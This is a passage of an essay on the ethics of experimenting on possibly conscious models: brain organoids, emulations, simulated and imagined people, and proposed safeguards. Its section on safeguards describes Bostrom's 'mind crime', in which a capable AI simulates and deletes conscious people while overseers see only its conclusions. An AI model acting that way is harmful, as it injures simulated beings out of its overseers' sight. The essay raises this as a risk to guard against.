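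Ben could instead learn from people who have already broken promises, so that no one is hurt for his benefit. Popper and Hänni think that relying only on such cases would give up much of the value of experimenting. They may be right, but that loss seems easier to accept when the alternative is creating someone in order to hurt her.

### Brain organoids

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain organoids, pea-sized clusters of human brain cells grown from stem cells. In *The Ethics of Experimenting with Human Brain Tissue* (2018), Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues explain that these models let researchers study how human brains work without risky procedures on people. Most treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders developed in animals fail in humans, so giving up on better models would itself seem unethical. But the closer a model gets to a working human brain, the more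 troubling it is to experiment on. As Greely (2018) describes the dilemma, ethical limits on experimenting with people's brains lead researchers to build substitutes, and the same limits start to apply to the substitutes as they improve. This description would also fit Ben's simulations.

The largest organoids in 2018 were about 4 millimetres across and had two or three million cells, while an adult brain has 86 billion neurons. Farahany and Greely thought the chance that such organoids could be conscious or feel distress was very remote. Researchers were already joining organoids into structures called assembloids. More recently, a Stanford team linked four organoids to model the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain, according to KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026). The bioethicist Alta Charo says this sounds disturbing until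 one understands that the network lacks the circuitry to feel pain.

If Charo is right, researchers can learn something about pain from a model that feels none, because they need to model only one part of the process accurately. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, similarly warn against confusing a response to a harmful stimulus with the experience of pain. They suggest paying particular attention to organoids that reproduce the reward pathways with which people evaluate things, since subjective suffering would require these. Researchers studying moral questions are more likely to need a model that reproduces this evaluation, which is the more worrying kind. Ben wants to know how bad it is for Clara when he fails to turn up, and he doesn't care how a signal reaches her brain.

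Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the possibility of conscious organoids. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that it is premature to dismiss it, since organoids keep acquiring other functions of a developing brain. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* responds that people generally assume brain tissue removed in surgery is unconscious and has no moral status, even though it can be much larger and more mature than an organoid and may have helped form memories. It is fair to ask for consistency between the two cases but, as Farahany and Greely point out, signs of consciousness in a living adult don't necessarily mean the same thing in isolated tissue. The assumption about surgical tissue is therefore hard to check as well.

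In *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues propose building neural systems up from simple parts to find better signs of consciousness. Two of them work for Cortical Labs, a company in this field. One proposed sign is neural criticality, a pattern of activity balanced between order and disorder. Researchers found nearly critical activity in a flat layer of neurons in a dish when they connected it to a simulated game. Kagan and colleagues conclude that criticality alone can't be a good sign of consciousness, which is reasonable if the neurons in the dish weren't conscious. Their method may rule out bad tests, but to find out where consciousness begins, somebody would have to build both conscious and non-conscious systems.

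For now, Ishida and colleagues recommend that researchers give a stronger justification the closer an organoid comes to being sentient, which they define as being able to have good or bad experiences. The research must have an important aim, the organoids must be necessary for it, and there must be no other method that is less troubling. They don't think sentience alone would justify a ban, because laboratories already do harmful research on mice, which are certainly sentient. A ban could also increase suffering if researchers used more animals instead. In the student's case, this approach would probably favour the rough simulation, which gives him less information than the finer one but is much less likely to hurt anyone.

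Official oversight is less developed. According to *Transforming Brain Organoids Into Functional Platforms*, most guidelines exempt organoids from specialised oversight because there is no evidence yet that they are conscious. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR, 2025) announced an update to the most influential guidelines, but it covered only models of embryos. In *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research*, Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025) called for a permanent international process to monitor the field.

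About 70 people met at Asilomar in California that November to discuss how to set one up. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that university review boards still consider one project at a time and that no international body watches the whole field. Nobody has yet drafted the guidelines the meeting called for. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) has called for best practice guidance.

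Whether an organoid or an emulation is more worrying depends on what one thinks consciousness requires. An organoid consists of living human cells but lacks most of a brain's organisation, while an emulation of Clara would have the organisation without the cells. Someone who thinks consciousness requires life should therefore be more concerned about a sophisticated organoid, even if the emulation would predict Clara's behaviour far better.

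### Safeguards for simulated people

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "mind crime" for wrongs that a very capable AI might do to conscious beings inside its own computations. To learn about human psychology, such a system might simulate vast numbers of people in detail, put them in various situations, and delete them when it had nothing more to learn. Chalmers's agency does the same on a much smaller scale. Mind crime would be hard to prevent, because people outside would see only the system's conclusions, and even if they could inspect its computations, they would need to know which ones were conscious.

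Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a way around this in a 2008 blog post, *Nonperson Predicates*. He wanted a test that could certify that a program is not a person. The test may return "don't know" as often as necessary, but it must never certify a program that is a person. It can therefore be useful without a complete theory of consciousness. For instance, it might certify Han's players but return "don't know" for an emulation of Clara.

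If a test could certify the student's rough simulation, p would fall to zero and the simulation would be worth 300,000 instead of 260,000. But a cautious test might certify only very simple programs, which would rule out many of the accurate ones. A more permissive test would have to rely on a disputed theory. Programmers who want accurate predictions would also have a reason to search for the most humanlike program that passes, and they would be likely to find any gap in the test that way.

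In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes treating an emulation as though it had the same mental properties as the animal it copies, so a researcher should treat an emulated mouse as she would a real one. This is easy to apply, because laboratories already have rules for mice. Emulations might also allow better pain relief, since a programmer could block pain signals without a drug's side effects.

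The proposal is less helpful for moral experiments. If Ben must treat an emulation of Clara as he would treat Clara, he can't use it to avoid wronging her. He could block its distress, but then he wouldn't learn how being let down affects her. The proposal is also unclear for simulated agents that don't copy any particular animal, and it could give too little protection to a faulty emulation that suffers more than the original would.

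The rule could also be too strict. If researchers gave emulated mice the same weight as real ones, they would have no moral reason to switch to emulations, even though a real mouse certainly feels pain and an emulated one only might. Ishida and colleagues similarly warn that restricting organoid research could increase animal suffering. It would be better to treat Sandberg's rule as a minimum standard of care for emulations, and still prefer an emulation to an animal if both would answer the question equally well.

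A simpler precaution is to save the results. If someone has already simulated Clara's bad Saturday, Ben can read the record instead of running the simulation again. This doesn't seem to make anyone feel it a second time, since the program doesn't work out her reactions again. But the record covers only what has already been simulated. If Ben asks how Clara would react to a better apology, someone has to compute the answer, and that might hurt someone.

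### Imagined people

Ben may not need a computer to create someone who matters morally. When he pictures Clara waiting beside her boxes, he uses the same brain that makes him conscious, so the objection that silicon is the wrong material for consciousness doesn't apply. Some people conclude that a vividly imagined person might have experiences of her own, in which case a thought experiment could harm her.

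One reply is that an imagined Clara can feel things only by borrowing Ben's capacity to feel them. If she were in agony, he would presumably notice and remember it, but people who imagine someone in agony usually feel only mild distress. Defenders of imagined people answer that they can feel no pain themselves while picturing someone whose pain makes her scream and pull away, so the pain might belong to her alone. But Ben could picture this just by knowing how people in pain behave, and he can also imagine Clara forgetting her own name without anyone forgetting anything.

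It is also hard to imagine another person in much detail. Ben can keep only a few of Clara's thoughts in mind at once, and he supplies most of them himself. The imagined Clara may still feel something, but it is unlikely to be much worse than the wince Ben feels on her behalf.
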